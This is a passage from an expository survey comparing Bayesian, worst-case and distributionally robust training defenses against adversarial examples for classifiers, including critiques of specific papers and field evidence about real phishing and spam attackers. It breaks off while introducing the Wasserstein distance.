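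This is a thin kind of uncertainty about an attacker. He still uses one known method with one known budget, and only the exact pixel values are in doubt. Their mixture distribution goes further. With probability 0.4 it only adds normal noise to the input. Otherwise it makes a noisy one-step attack with $\varepsilon = 1$, and chooses with equal probability among three quantities to increase: the cross-entropy, a loss taken from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, or the entropy of the prediction, which measures how undecided the network is. An attacker who increases the entropy wants the network to be unsure, whatever label it gives, so this mixture does cover some uncertainty about his aims. (The main text describes a richer mixture that includes multi-step PGD. The appendix, which gives the probabilities, lists only one-step attacks, "for computational ease".)

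A third option is to learn the distribution. A second neural network receives the image and its label, and produces a mean and a standard deviation for the change to each pixel. Drawing each change from a normal distribution with those values and adding it to the pixel gives the attacked image. In every batch, the developer first updates the attacking network to increase the classifier's loss, then updates the classifier on fresh draws. She doesn't have to specify any attack in advance, but she must assume that the attacker wants the highest loss.

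Arce and colleagues also train some networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. In Bayesian terms, a defender who trains this way expects the attacker to leave half of all inputs unchanged. The min-max objective can't represent this belief because its attacker alters every input.

### Simulating an attacker with limited knowledge

Gallego and colleagues devote the second half of their paper to a training-phase defense for models that have gradients, and they try to represent what the attacker doesn't know. They start from the classification rule of the deployed defense, in which the defender averages over the clean inputs that could have produced the one she received. She needs $p(x \mid x')$, the probability of each original given the altered input, but it is much easier to simulate $p(x' \mid x)$, an attack on a known original.

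They get around the difficult direction by training a network for which the difference hardly matters. For a clean input $x$ with label $y$ and a simulated attack $x'$, training maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid x, \theta) + \log p(y \mid x', \theta) - |f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x')| - |\log p(x \mid \theta) - \log p(x' \mid \theta)|.$$

The first two terms reward correct answers on the clean and attacked inputs. The third, like adversarial logit pairing, penalizes differences between the two inputs' raw scores $f_\theta$, which the network turns into probabilities. The last term requires the network to assign similar probabilities to the two inputs themselves.

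An ordinary classifier gives the probability of a label given an input, but not the probability of the input itself. Gallego and colleagues obtain the latter by treating the raw score for label $y$ as the logarithm of an unscaled joint probability of $x$ and $y$. The scaling constant is usually impossible to compute, but it cancels in the difference between two inputs' log probabilities. They argue that if training meets the condition the penalty encourages, the defender can classify $x'$ directly without inferring the original input. The penalty doesn't guarantee that condition, so how closely training meets it has to be measured.

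One paper describes training on the fast gradient sign method as sampling from a point mass at the adversarial example the method outputs. It proposes a replacement that turns the search for adversarial examples into a random walk.

1. Draw the number of steps from a Poisson distribution.
2. Draw the step size $\alpha$ from a gamma distribution, or from a rescaled beta distribution that excludes uselessly large and small values.
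3. At each step, move the input by $\alpha$ times the gradient of the loss and add normal noise with variance $2\alpha$.
4. Use the final position as the attacked input.

Steps of this kind are called Langevin dynamics. With small steps and enough time, the walk visits each input with a frequency proportional to a target density, here exp(loss). This is the weighting in the third row of the table, under which the strong attack is nine times as likely as the weak one. A few large steps only approximate this density. The printed algorithm does not project onto a ball, so the number of steps, their size and the noise determine how far an attack can go. A developer can add more uncertainty by choosing at random between this kind of attack and another, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

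So far, the uncertainty has been the defender's, about the attacker's method. The attacker may also be uncertain about the defender's model, and Gallego and colleagues offer two ways to simulate this. If he doesn't know what type of model she uses, the simulation can choose at random between attacking a logistic regression and a neural network. If he knows the type but not the parameters, the defender keeps several copies of her network, each with parameters sampled from an approximate posterior, and simulates attacks on all of them. She updates the copies with another noisy gradient method and averages their predictions at the end.

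As printed, however, the algorithm trains each copy on the attack computed against that same copy. In any single update, the simulated attacker therefore has full knowledge of the network he is attacking, and only the variation among copies represents his ignorance. To model a poorly informed attacker, the algorithm would presumably also need to train each copy on attacks computed against the others.

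The attacker's aims are also simpler in the large-scale version than in the first half of the paper, where his gains from each kind of mistake are random and he attacks only bad objects. Here he raises the loss on every training example, like the attacker in the min-max objective. Adversarial risk analysis was meant to drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's aims, knowledge and budget. This algorithm treats his budget as uncertain and partly relaxes the assumption about his knowledge, but it again treats his aims as known.

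### Two sampling rules that don't fit together

In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu had already combined an attacker who samples his attacks with a defender who samples her parameters. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean training data, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ an attacked version, and $L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; \theta)$ the total loss on it. The attacker draws from

$$p(\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid \theta, \mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\big\{L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; \theta) - \kappa\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})\big\},$$

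and the learner draws from

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \propto \exp\big\{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; \theta)\big\}\, p(\theta).$$

The cost $c$ grows with the size of the changes, and the constant $\kappa$ determines its weight. According to online study notes on *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (NeurIPS 2018), $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance between each input and its altered version. Large changes are therefore improbable but still possible, whereas a perturbation ball excludes them.

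Training alternates between the two rules. The algorithm runs Langevin dynamics on a batch of inputs, with the current parameters fixed, to produce attacked inputs. It then holds those inputs fixed and takes noisy gradient steps on the parameters. The developer discards the parameters from an initial period, keeps those from many later rounds, and averages the model's predictions on new inputs across the saved parameters.

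This procedure has the form of Gibbs sampling, which samples from a joint distribution of two unknowns by drawing each in turn from its distribution given the other. Gibbs sampling works when both conditional distributions come from the same joint distribution, but Arce and colleagues prove that the two used here do not.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a joint distribution of $\theta$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ that produces both rules. To agree with the learner's rule, it must have the form

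$$p(\theta, \tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \exp\big\{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; \theta)\big\}\, p(\theta)\, g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $g$ may depend on the data but not on $\theta$. Now fix $\theta$ and read off the attacker's rule from the same formula. It is proportional to $\exp\{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}};\theta)\}\, g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})$. For this to match the rule that Ye and Zhu gave him, $g$ would have to satisfy

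$$g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\big\{2L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; \theta) - \kappa\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})\big\}.$$

The right side depends on $\theta$ through the loss, but $g$ must not depend on $\theta$, so no such joint distribution exists. The proof omits one exception. If the loss were the sum of a term that depends only on $\theta$ and a term that depends only on the data, the dependence on $\theta$ would be absorbed into the constant of proportionality. But any given attack would then raise the loss by the same amount for every network, so robust training would have no benefit.

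An invented example with two parameter settings, two attacks, a flat prior and equal costs shows where the conflict comes from. Each attack causes a loss of 1 to one setting and 0 to the other, and each setting is vulnerable to a different attack. Given an attack, the learner's rule has probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$ of selecting the setting that withstands it. Given a setting, the attacker's rule has the same probability of selecting the attack that beats it. If both rules came from one joint distribution, the pairs with zero loss would have to make up both 73% and 27% of it, which is impossible.

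The alternating procedure still settles into a steady pattern in this case, with both settings equally common. But 73% of the pairs recorded after the learner's turns would have a low loss, compared with 27% of those recorded after the attacker's turns. In a proper Gibbs sampler, once settled, the percentage would be the same after either player's turns.

In 2018, a conference reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* came close to identifying the problem. The reviewer noted that the paper didn't analyze the joint posterior and that readers would find it hard to tell which distribution over the learner's parameters the algorithm ends up with. After the authors replied, the reviewer still urged them to define the distribution of attacked data when the parameters aren't given, since they had defined it only for known parameters. The later proof shows that no definition could have made both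 rules correct.

Arce and colleagues say that their criticism is formal and doesn't concern how useful the algorithm is in practice. A developer can still run it and obtain a collection of networks, each adjusted to attacks sampled against earlier ones. Averaging their predictions may well make the classifier more robust. But she can't call the average a Bayesian prediction, or rely on the theory of Gibbs sampling to determine what the collection represents.

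### Abram

The inconsistency disappears if only the attacker samples. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, keep the random attacker but let the defender minimize an ordinary function of her parameters. Their algorithm is called Abram, short for Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler. For a perturbation $\delta$ inside the ball, the attack density is

$$\pi_\gamma(\delta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\{\gamma L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\}}{\int_{\|\delta'\| \le \varepsilon} \exp\{\gamma L(\theta, x+\delta', y)\}\, d\delta'},$$

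and it is zero outside. The defender minimizes the expected loss under this density, $F(\theta) = \int L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\, \pi_\gamma(\delta \mid \theta)\, d\delta$, averaged over the training examples. Ding and colleagues call the attacker Bayesian because his density has the form of a posterior. He starts with a uniform prior over the ball and multiplies it by exp(γ × loss), which takes the place of a likelihood. They concede that it isn't a usual likelihood, since it doesn't correspond to any particular model of noise. With $\gamma = 1$ it is the reciprocal of the defender's own likelihood, so whatever her network explains well becomes improbable as an attack.

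The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly the attacker favors damaging perturbations. At $\gamma = 0$ the density is constant, so the attack is uniform random noise from the ball. As $\gamma$ grows toward infinity, the density concentrates on the perturbation with the largest loss, or is shared among several if they tie, and the problem becomes adversarial training. The paper states this limit correctly but then mistakenly writes that the two training problems are identical "for γ = 0", when by its own argument this holds as $\gamma \to \infty$. In the two-attack example, the expected loss is 1.20 at $\gamma = 0$, 1.75 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 2.08 at $\gamma = 1$ and 2.28 at $\gamma = 2$, close to the worst case of 2.30.

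For images, the attack can approach the worst case much more slowly as $\gamma$ grows. Damaging perturbations are rare in a high-dimensional ball, so random noise is a poor attack. Suppose they fill a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the ball and the loss there is higher by 5. At $\gamma = 1$ the density multiplies their share by only $e^5$, and the attack still behaves like noise. They become as likely as all other perturbations together only at about $\gamma = 10$. On its own, $\gamma$ is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's strength, which also depends on the network and the ball.

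Because the attack density depends on $\theta$, the gradient of the expected loss has two parts:

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[\nabla_\theta L\big] + \gamma\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(L, \nabla_\theta L\big).$$

The first term is the average gradient over attacks. The covariance term accounts for the attacker's response, since changing the parameters changes the loss at each perturbation and therefore how often he chooses it. Adversarial training has no such term because, by Danskin's theorem, the shift in the worst perturbation has no first-order effect on the largest loss. An attacker who samples isn't at a maximum, so the shift in his behavior does have a first-order effect on the expected loss.

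The covariance term can reverse the sign of an attack's contribution to the gradient. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, the average alone would multiply the strong attack's loss gradient by 0.9 and the weak attack's by 0.1. With the covariance included, the factors become 1.10 and −0.10, so training pushes up the loss at the weak attack. If the weak attack becomes somewhat more damaging, the attacker chooses it more often and the strong attack less often, and the expected loss falls. The weak attack acts as a decoy, but only for an attacker who samples from this density. An attacker who looks for the largest loss would ignore it.

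Neither part of the gradient has a formula for a neural network, and drawing independent samples from $\pi_\gamma$ is usually impossible. Abram approximates both parts with $N$ particles, each a candidate perturbation that moves within the ball. Over a short time step $h$, the algorithm does the following.

1. It moves every particle by $h\gamma \nabla_\delta L$, which increases the loss, and adds normal noise with variance $2h$.
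2. If a particle would leave the ball, it reflects the particle back inside.
3. It computes the average of $\nabla_\theta L$ over the particles, and the covariance between their losses and these gradients.
4. It moves the parameters by $-h$ times the average plus $\gamma$ times the covariance.

The particles perform Langevin dynamics with the attack density as their target. If the parameters were fixed, the particles would eventually follow that density, but running them to convergence after every parameter update would take too long. Abram instead updates the parameters and particles together, on the assumption that the particles stay close to the attack density as it changes. Ding and colleagues prove that, as $N$ grows, the system approaches a limiting equation in which each particle's motion depends on the distribution of all the particles. They also give conditions under which the solution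 of that equation converges to the minimizer of $F$ at an exponential rate.

Ye and Zhu's procedure lacks this kind of guarantee. Both algorithms alternate noisy steps on the attacks with steps on the parameters, but Abram has a stated objective, $F$. A developer who left out the covariance term would no longer be following the gradient of $F$.

### Letting the training find the distribution

All the distributions so far depend on something the developer chooses beforehand, such as a noise level, a set of mixture probabilities or a value of $\gamma$. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, instead search for the most damaging distribution of perturbations around each training input. They argue that adversarial training relies on one search method, so a network can overfit to the perturbations that method finds. Restarting PGD from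 random points may not help much, because the results tend to lie close together. They want robustness against other attacks within the same ball, and make no claim about attackers with a larger budget or a different kind of change.

A plain search over distributions achieves nothing new. The expected loss under any distribution on the ball is at most the largest loss in the ball, and a point mass on the worst perturbation attains it. The search would therefore collapse to a point mass, and the method would reduce to adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for spread:

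$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_i}\big[L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the family of allowed distributions, and $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of $p_i$, which increases as the distribution spreads out. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of entropy relative to damage. If $\mathcal{P}$ contained every density on the ball, the solution would be Abram's attack density with $\gamma = 1/\lambda$. As described, the learned attack distribution of Arce and colleagues has no entropy term, so nothing in it directly rewards spread.

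For their main version, Dong and colleagues describe each perturbation as

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \tanh(u_i), \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_i^2)\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Each training input has its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, which contain one mean and one standard deviation per pixel. Training proceeds in rounds.

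1. For every input in the batch, draw $k$ perturbations from the current distribution.
2. Estimate how the expected loss plus the entropy term changes with $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, and move both in the direction that increases it.
3. Repeat these two steps $T$ times.
4. Draw perturbations from the resulting distribution and update the network to lower its expected loss on them.

The last step holds the distribution fixed and needs no covariance term, even though the distribution depends on the network. The attacker maximizes the same quantity that the defender minimizes, including the entropy term, so a small shift in the attacker's distribution has no first-order effect on that quantity. Dong and colleagues justify this step by proving a version of Danskin's theorem for distributions. They assume that the loss is smooth in the parameters and that the densities in $\mathcal{P}$ are bounded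 and can't change arbitrarily sharply. Point masses don't meet the condition on densities, so the theorem covers the spread-out distributions that the method uses but not the limit where the method becomes adversarial training. Like Danskin's original theorem, it also requires the inner search to reach the true maximum, which $T$ gradient steps can't guarantee.

The search finds more varied attacks than PGD. For 100 test images and an ordinary network, perturbed versions of the same image were 1.95 apart on average in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. But the normal distribution limits the variety because it treats pixels as independent, so it can't represent an attacker who uses one of two quite different patterns, each of which works only as a whole. Dong and colleagues note that their method would also work with more flexible distributions.

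It is also slow, because with $k$ draws at every step the search takes about $k$ times as long as PGD with the same number of steps. Dong and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which a neural network computes the means and standard deviations from the image, so they don't have to be fitted separately for each input. In a third version, the network also receives random numbers between −1 and 1 and turns them into a perturbation. Its output can follow almost any distribution, including ones whose density has no formula.

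In Dong and colleagues' method, the spread in these distributions comes from the entropy term and the developer's choice of $\lambda$, not from a forecast of the attacker. The distribution is otherwise as damaging as the search can make it. A Bayesian defender would want to know whose uncertainty $\lambda$ measures, but this doesn't matter to a defender who only wants to cover more of the ball than PGD does.

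## The worst-case view: a defender should not bet on the attacker's choice

A defender may want to cover the whole perturbation ball without forecasting anything about the attacker, mainly because he moves second. She trains and deploys a model, then may leave it unchanged for months while he studies it and chooses an attack, which need not be one she predicted.

### An attacker who moves second

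The two spam filters from the earlier example show the danger. The keyword filter lets through 20% of plain spam and 60% of disguised spam, and the sender filter lets through 40% and 50%. Suppose spammers disguised 10% of their messages last year, and the company expects the same next year. It expects the keyword filter to let through $0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 24\%$ of spam and the sender filter 41%, so it installs the keyword filter. But disguised messages now get through three times as often as plain ones. If disguising a message takes little effort, spammers will start to disguise all their messages, and the keyword filter will let through 60% of them, while the sender filter would have let through at most 50%.

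Researchers who defend image classifiers have made the same mistake. Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defenses that had done well against the attacks their inventors tried. One defense used a second network to estimate how probable an image was, and flagged the improbable ones. It caught 99.7% of attacked CIFAR10 images, with false alarms on 1% of clean ones. Uesato and colleagues then searched for images that fooled the classifier and scored as probable, and the detector caught none of them.

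Another defense, a network that cleans up images before classification, had performed strongly in a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know about it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its accuracy fell from 75% to 0% once the attacker treated the cleaning network and the classifier as one network. A third defense padded and resized each image at random, so the attacker could not predict exactly what image the classifier would receive. Searching for a change that worked on average over the random choices still reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

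The argument is weaker against adversarial risk analysis (ARA) than against a fixed forecast. ARA's forecast, $p_D(a \mid d)$, is conditional on the defense $d$, so the company would predict the attacker's reply to each filter separately. Rios Insua and colleagues model an attacker with full access to the classifier as the second mover in a sequential game. They model an attacker with no information about the classifier as a player in a simultaneous game, where neither side sees the other's choice, so the forecast need not depend on the defense. Random noise is also a fixed forecast, because its distribution is the same for every network.

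However, an attacker can often turn the simultaneous game into a sequential one by probing the system. A conditional forecast can also be wrong. If the company overestimates how hard it is to disguise spam, it will underestimate how much spammers will respond to the keyword filter.

### Safe on average

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label on exactly 1% of the perturbation ball around some image. It is 99% accurate against perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball, but an attacker who can search the ball finds the bad 1% and succeeds every time. Even without gradients, an attacker who draws perturbations at random and can see whether each one works has a 63% chance of success within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

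Averaged training can rank such a classifier above a safer one. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the good part of the ball and 0.01 on the bad part, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.056. A second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 everywhere. No perturbation in the ball fools it, but averaged training ranks it lower because its average loss is 0.105. Adversarial training ranks the second classifier higher because its largest loss is 0.105, compared with 4.61 for the first.

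A defender who has bounded the largest loss in the ball has also bounded the expected loss against every attacker who stays inside it, since no average over the ball can exceed the largest loss. A bound on the expected loss under a single attack distribution $p$ is much weaker. By Markov's inequality, if the expected loss under $p$ is $m$, the loss reaches $t$ with probability at most $m/t$. With $m = 0.056$, an attacker who follows $p$ could still cause a loss of 4.61 up to 1.2% of the time, and a different attacker could cause it more often.

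Uesato and colleagues draw the same distinction for whole inputs. Where even one failure would be catastrophic, they would like to bound the worst-case risk, which is the largest loss over all inputs that could occur. Nobody can compute this. The space of inputs is too large to search, and the search would need the correct label of every input, which is what the model is supposed to supply. They therefore use adversarial risk as a proxy:

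$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $N_\varepsilon(x)$ contains the possible inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every input in this neighborhood has the same correct label as $x$, so the search needs no further labels.

The proxy takes the worst case over perturbations but still averages over the original inputs. A network can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still fail on a few unusual, unaltered photographs. So the worst-case defender also relies on a probability distribution, the one that produced her data. She has better reason to trust it than a forecast of the attacker, because she has thousands of samples from it and ordinary photographs do not change in response to her classifier.

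### What a certificate adds

The guarantee holds for the true maximum, but PGD finds only a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true adversarial risk and its risk under a particular attack the model's obscurity to that attack. For an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, this difference seems to be small. They attacked the network with a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone, and the share of images on which it succeeded but PGD failed was only 0.2%. They admit that this is far from conclusive, since both searches could miss the same perturbation.

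A certificate gives an upper bound on the maximum. To compute it, the developer replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one, called a relaxation, which allows every real attack within the ball and some impossible ones. If none of these can change the label, no real attack within the ball can.

For example, suppose a small network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and gives the correct label whenever $s = 1 - h_1 - h_2$ is positive. The clean input is $(0, 0)$, and the attacker may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$. Either hidden unit can reach $2\varepsilon$. A simple relaxation lets both do so at once, which gives $s \ge 1 - 4\varepsilon$. But their sum never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so the true minimum of $s$ is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the relaxed bound is 0.2, which proves that the input is safe. For $\varepsilon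 = 0.4$, the true minimum is still 0.2, but the relaxed bound is $-0.6$, so the developer cannot use it to prove safety. Because a loose bound can fail to prove that a robust network is safe, some developers train the network to bring the relaxed bound close to the true minimum.

Averaging can also produce a certificate if the defender does it at prediction time. In randomized smoothing, which Arce and colleagues obtain as a special case of their deployed defense, the defender adds normal noise to the received input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a label wins a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation with Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a share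 of 99%, this limit is about $2.33\sigma$.

The classifier that fails on 1% of the ball was also right 99% of the time, but an attacker could change its answer with a single altered image. Under smoothing, the attacker has to move the input far enough that the classifier gets half of its noisy copies wrong. But the defender has to run the network many times for each prediction, and in practice she has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of votes.

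These certificates apply to one input at a time. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of failure on future inputs. It begins with support vector regression, which predicts an interval for a number rather than a label. The user surrounds each data point with a region of possible alterations, and a misprediction occurs if any point in that region falls outside the predicted interval. Training uses only a finite number of altered versions of each example, but a statistic of the training set gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of a misprediction anywhere in the region.

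Their method needs no test data. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, but the user doesn't need to know that distribution. The user can also repeat the calculation for larger or differently shaped regions without retraining, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can see how quickly her risk grows with it.

### The guesses that remain

Bayesian statisticians can answer that the worst-case defender is guessing too, because someone has to choose the norm and the value of $\varepsilon$. A certificate for $\varepsilon = 8$ does not cover a change of 9, so a defender who relies on it treats changes larger than 8 as if they had zero probability.

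A defender who uses a perturbation ball has to guess what the attacker can do, but not how often he will do each thing, as she would with an attack distribution. The attacker can make a guess about frequencies wrong by changing his mind, while his limits are usually harder for him to change. A spammer, for instance, can't disguise a message so heavily that nobody can read it.

The Bayesians can also point out that few worst-case defenders have the guarantee their argument relies on. Without a certificate, a developer has trained only against PGD, and Arce and colleagues object that this prepares her for one specific threat. The small gap Uesato and colleagues found suggests that PGD represents other attackers inside the same ball fairly well, so the objection is stronger for attackers who leave the ball.

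Their remaining reply is that many attackers lack the full knowledge that the inner maximum assumes. That would justify replacing the maximum with a forecast if the defender had some basis for forecasting.

### Where an attack distribution would come from

A developer can set up the attack distributions that Arce and colleagues use, such as a noisy gradient attack or a network that learns to attack, without information about real attackers. Rios Insua and colleagues, by contrast, want the defender to work out what the attacker gains from each outcome and to use a security assessment to determine which parts of her system he can observe and which he can alter.

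Gallego and colleagues model the attacker this way in their malware example, where half of the programs are malicious. He may change one of the 76 yes-or-no features of each malicious program. A malicious program that passes as harmless is worth 0.7 to him, whatever its type. To predict how the defender will treat an altered program, he averages her classifier's probabilities over a sample of 40 programs that differ from it in one feature.

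The defender knows neither his gain nor his predictions, so she describes each with a beta distribution. She can calculate its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from a mean $m$ and a variance $v$:

$$\alpha = m^2\left(\frac{1-m}{v} - \frac{1}{m}\right), \qquad \beta = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right).$$

Gallego and colleagues set $v$ to a tenth of the largest variance at which the distribution still has a single peak. For the gain, which has a mean of 0.7, this gives $\alpha \approx 29.6$, $\beta \approx 12.7$ and a standard deviation of 0.07. The defender is then almost certain that the gain lies between 0.5 and 0.9. For a predicted probability with a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.09.

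When a program arrives, the defender simulates attacks on possible originals, keeps the originals whose attacked versions are close to the program on the 12 most influential features, and averages her classifier's predictions over those originals.

The undefended classifier was 68% accurate on unaltered programs and 52% accurate under attack. The ARA defense raised accuracy under attack to 66%, recovering 14 of the 16 points lost. Gallego and colleagues also tried a cruder defense that treated every program one feature away from the received one as an equally likely original. It was 52% accurate under attack, the same as with no defense. Spreading probability over possible attacks improved accuracy only when the distribution reflected what the attacker was trying to do.

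The test was favorable, however, because Gallego and colleagues centered the defender's beta distributions on the attacker's true values, so her forecast was right on average. Her uncertainty about his gain made no difference. Only one label benefits him, so his expected utility is his gain multiplied by the probability of that label, and the same altered program is best for any positive gain. Her only relevant uncertainty was about his predictions, and it was modest. The 14 points therefore measure the value of a nearly correct forecast. Gallego and colleagues didn't test a wrong forecast in this example or compare ARA with a defender who prepares for the worst change to a single feature.

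### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined a month of records from a security company whose image classifiers detect phishing pages, which are copies of real websites that trick people into entering their passwords. For the 40 most-imitated websites, the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. In 25 of the 100, the phisher had changed the style of the company's name. Other pages had a blurred logo (23), a cropped image (20) or no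 company name at all (16), and some combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers probably didn't use gradient calculations to make these pages, but say they can't be certain without asking them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which studies how people react to the same pages, repeats the caution. The sample is also limited to pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would exclude a very good adversarial example, which the detector would confidently accept as harmless.

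Other work supports the same conclusion but adds little independent evidence about attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real attacks. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can't obtain the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector and that outsiders can't freely query one. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has seen gradients used in a real intrusion.

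This evidence suggests that typical attackers do not behave like the all-knowing attacker in the min-max objective. It also points to a problem for the worst-case defender, because most of the phishers' tricks lie far outside any small norm ball. A network with a perfect certificate for $\varepsilon = 8$ would have no guarantee against a page with its logo cropped out.

An attacker without gradients can still search for changes that evade a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that real attackers don't use gradients by assuming they would follow much the same strategy, but try changes at random and keep the best one. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which contestants, who saw only the detectors' scores, had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Within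 six weeks, four teams had got every page past every detector. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of web code and used 320 queries, while the fourth team, which probably automated its search, used 9,982.

Contestants could query the detectors as often as they liked, but real defenders can make that harder. Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defense. The first checks for automated activity, which stops most attempts to query the system repeatedly, and a spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer blocked him. A defender with such protections has some reason to expect a poorly informed attacker, whereas one who publishes her model's weights has no such reason.

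Field data alone can't give the defender the attack distribution she needs. The counts from the phishing pages show what phishers did against the detector in use in July 2022, so they are evidence about $p_D(a \mid d)$ only for that value of $d$. She needs a forecast for the detector she is about to install, and if it handles blurred logos well, phishers have a reason to stop blurring them. To predict what they will do next, she has to reason from their aims, costs and knowledge, for which there is much less data.

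### If the forecast is wrong

In the spam example, the company thought that every cost of a disguise between 0 and 1 was equally likely. It installed the keyword filter because it expected that filter to let through 36% of spam and the sender filter 41%. Suppose that the costs really lie between 0 and 0.5. Spammers then disguise 80% of their messages against the keyword filter and 20% against the sender filter, so the keyword filter lets through 52% of spam and the sender filter 42%. A worst-case defender would have installed the sender filter, which lets through ten percentage points less spam than the keyword filter in this case, but five points more if the company's forecast is right.

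For a perturbation ball, the damage depends on how far the attacker departs from the forecast. Let $p$ be the forecast density and $q$ the attacker's real one, and suppose that $q$ is nowhere more than $r$ times as large as $p$. Since the loss is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[L] \le r\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[L].$$

The classifier that fails on 1% of the ball has an average loss of 0.056 under a uniform forecast. If the attacker at most doubles the density anywhere, his expected damage is at most 0.112. If he concentrates on the bad 1%, then $r = 100$ and his actual damage is 4.61, but the bound is 5.6, which is too weak to be useful. An attacker who always picks one perturbation has no finite $r$, so the average loss under a spread-out distribution doesn't bound the damage he can do.

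The defender can protect herself by putting probability $w$ on the most damaging perturbation, since the attacker may search for it, and spreading the rest as before. Her expected loss is then at least $w$ times the largest loss, so if she gets it down to $m$, the largest loss is at most $m/w$. Even a small $w$ can change her choice. She switches from the classifier with the bad 1% to the one that is 90% confident everywhere once $w$ exceeds about 1.1%. A Bayesian who is unsure whether the attacker can search would probably give that possibility more than 1.1%.

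The order-of-play argument therefore counts more against distributions that leave out the searching attacker than against Bayesian methods in general. But to include the most damaging perturbation in her distribution, the defender has to run the same search as adversarial training at every update, so the bound $m/w$ is only as reliable as that search.

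## The distributionally robust view: a worst case over distributions

A defender who gives a searching attacker probability $w$ still has to pick a value for $w$, and she may not trust any single value. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lets her work with a set of probability distributions instead. She chooses the parameters that minimize the largest expected loss over the set:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

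The set $\mathcal{U}$ is called the ambiguity set. The idea is much older than adversarial training. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2021) traces it to an inventory problem where a shopkeeper must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand. In the adversarial case, $Q$ is a distribution of attacked data, and $\mathcal{U}$ usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, so the defender's choice of distance measure matters a lot.

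### The cost of moving data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other by moving probability around. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability goes from each starting point $x$ to each destination $x'$. For an order $p \ge 1$ and a distance $d$ between inputs,

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

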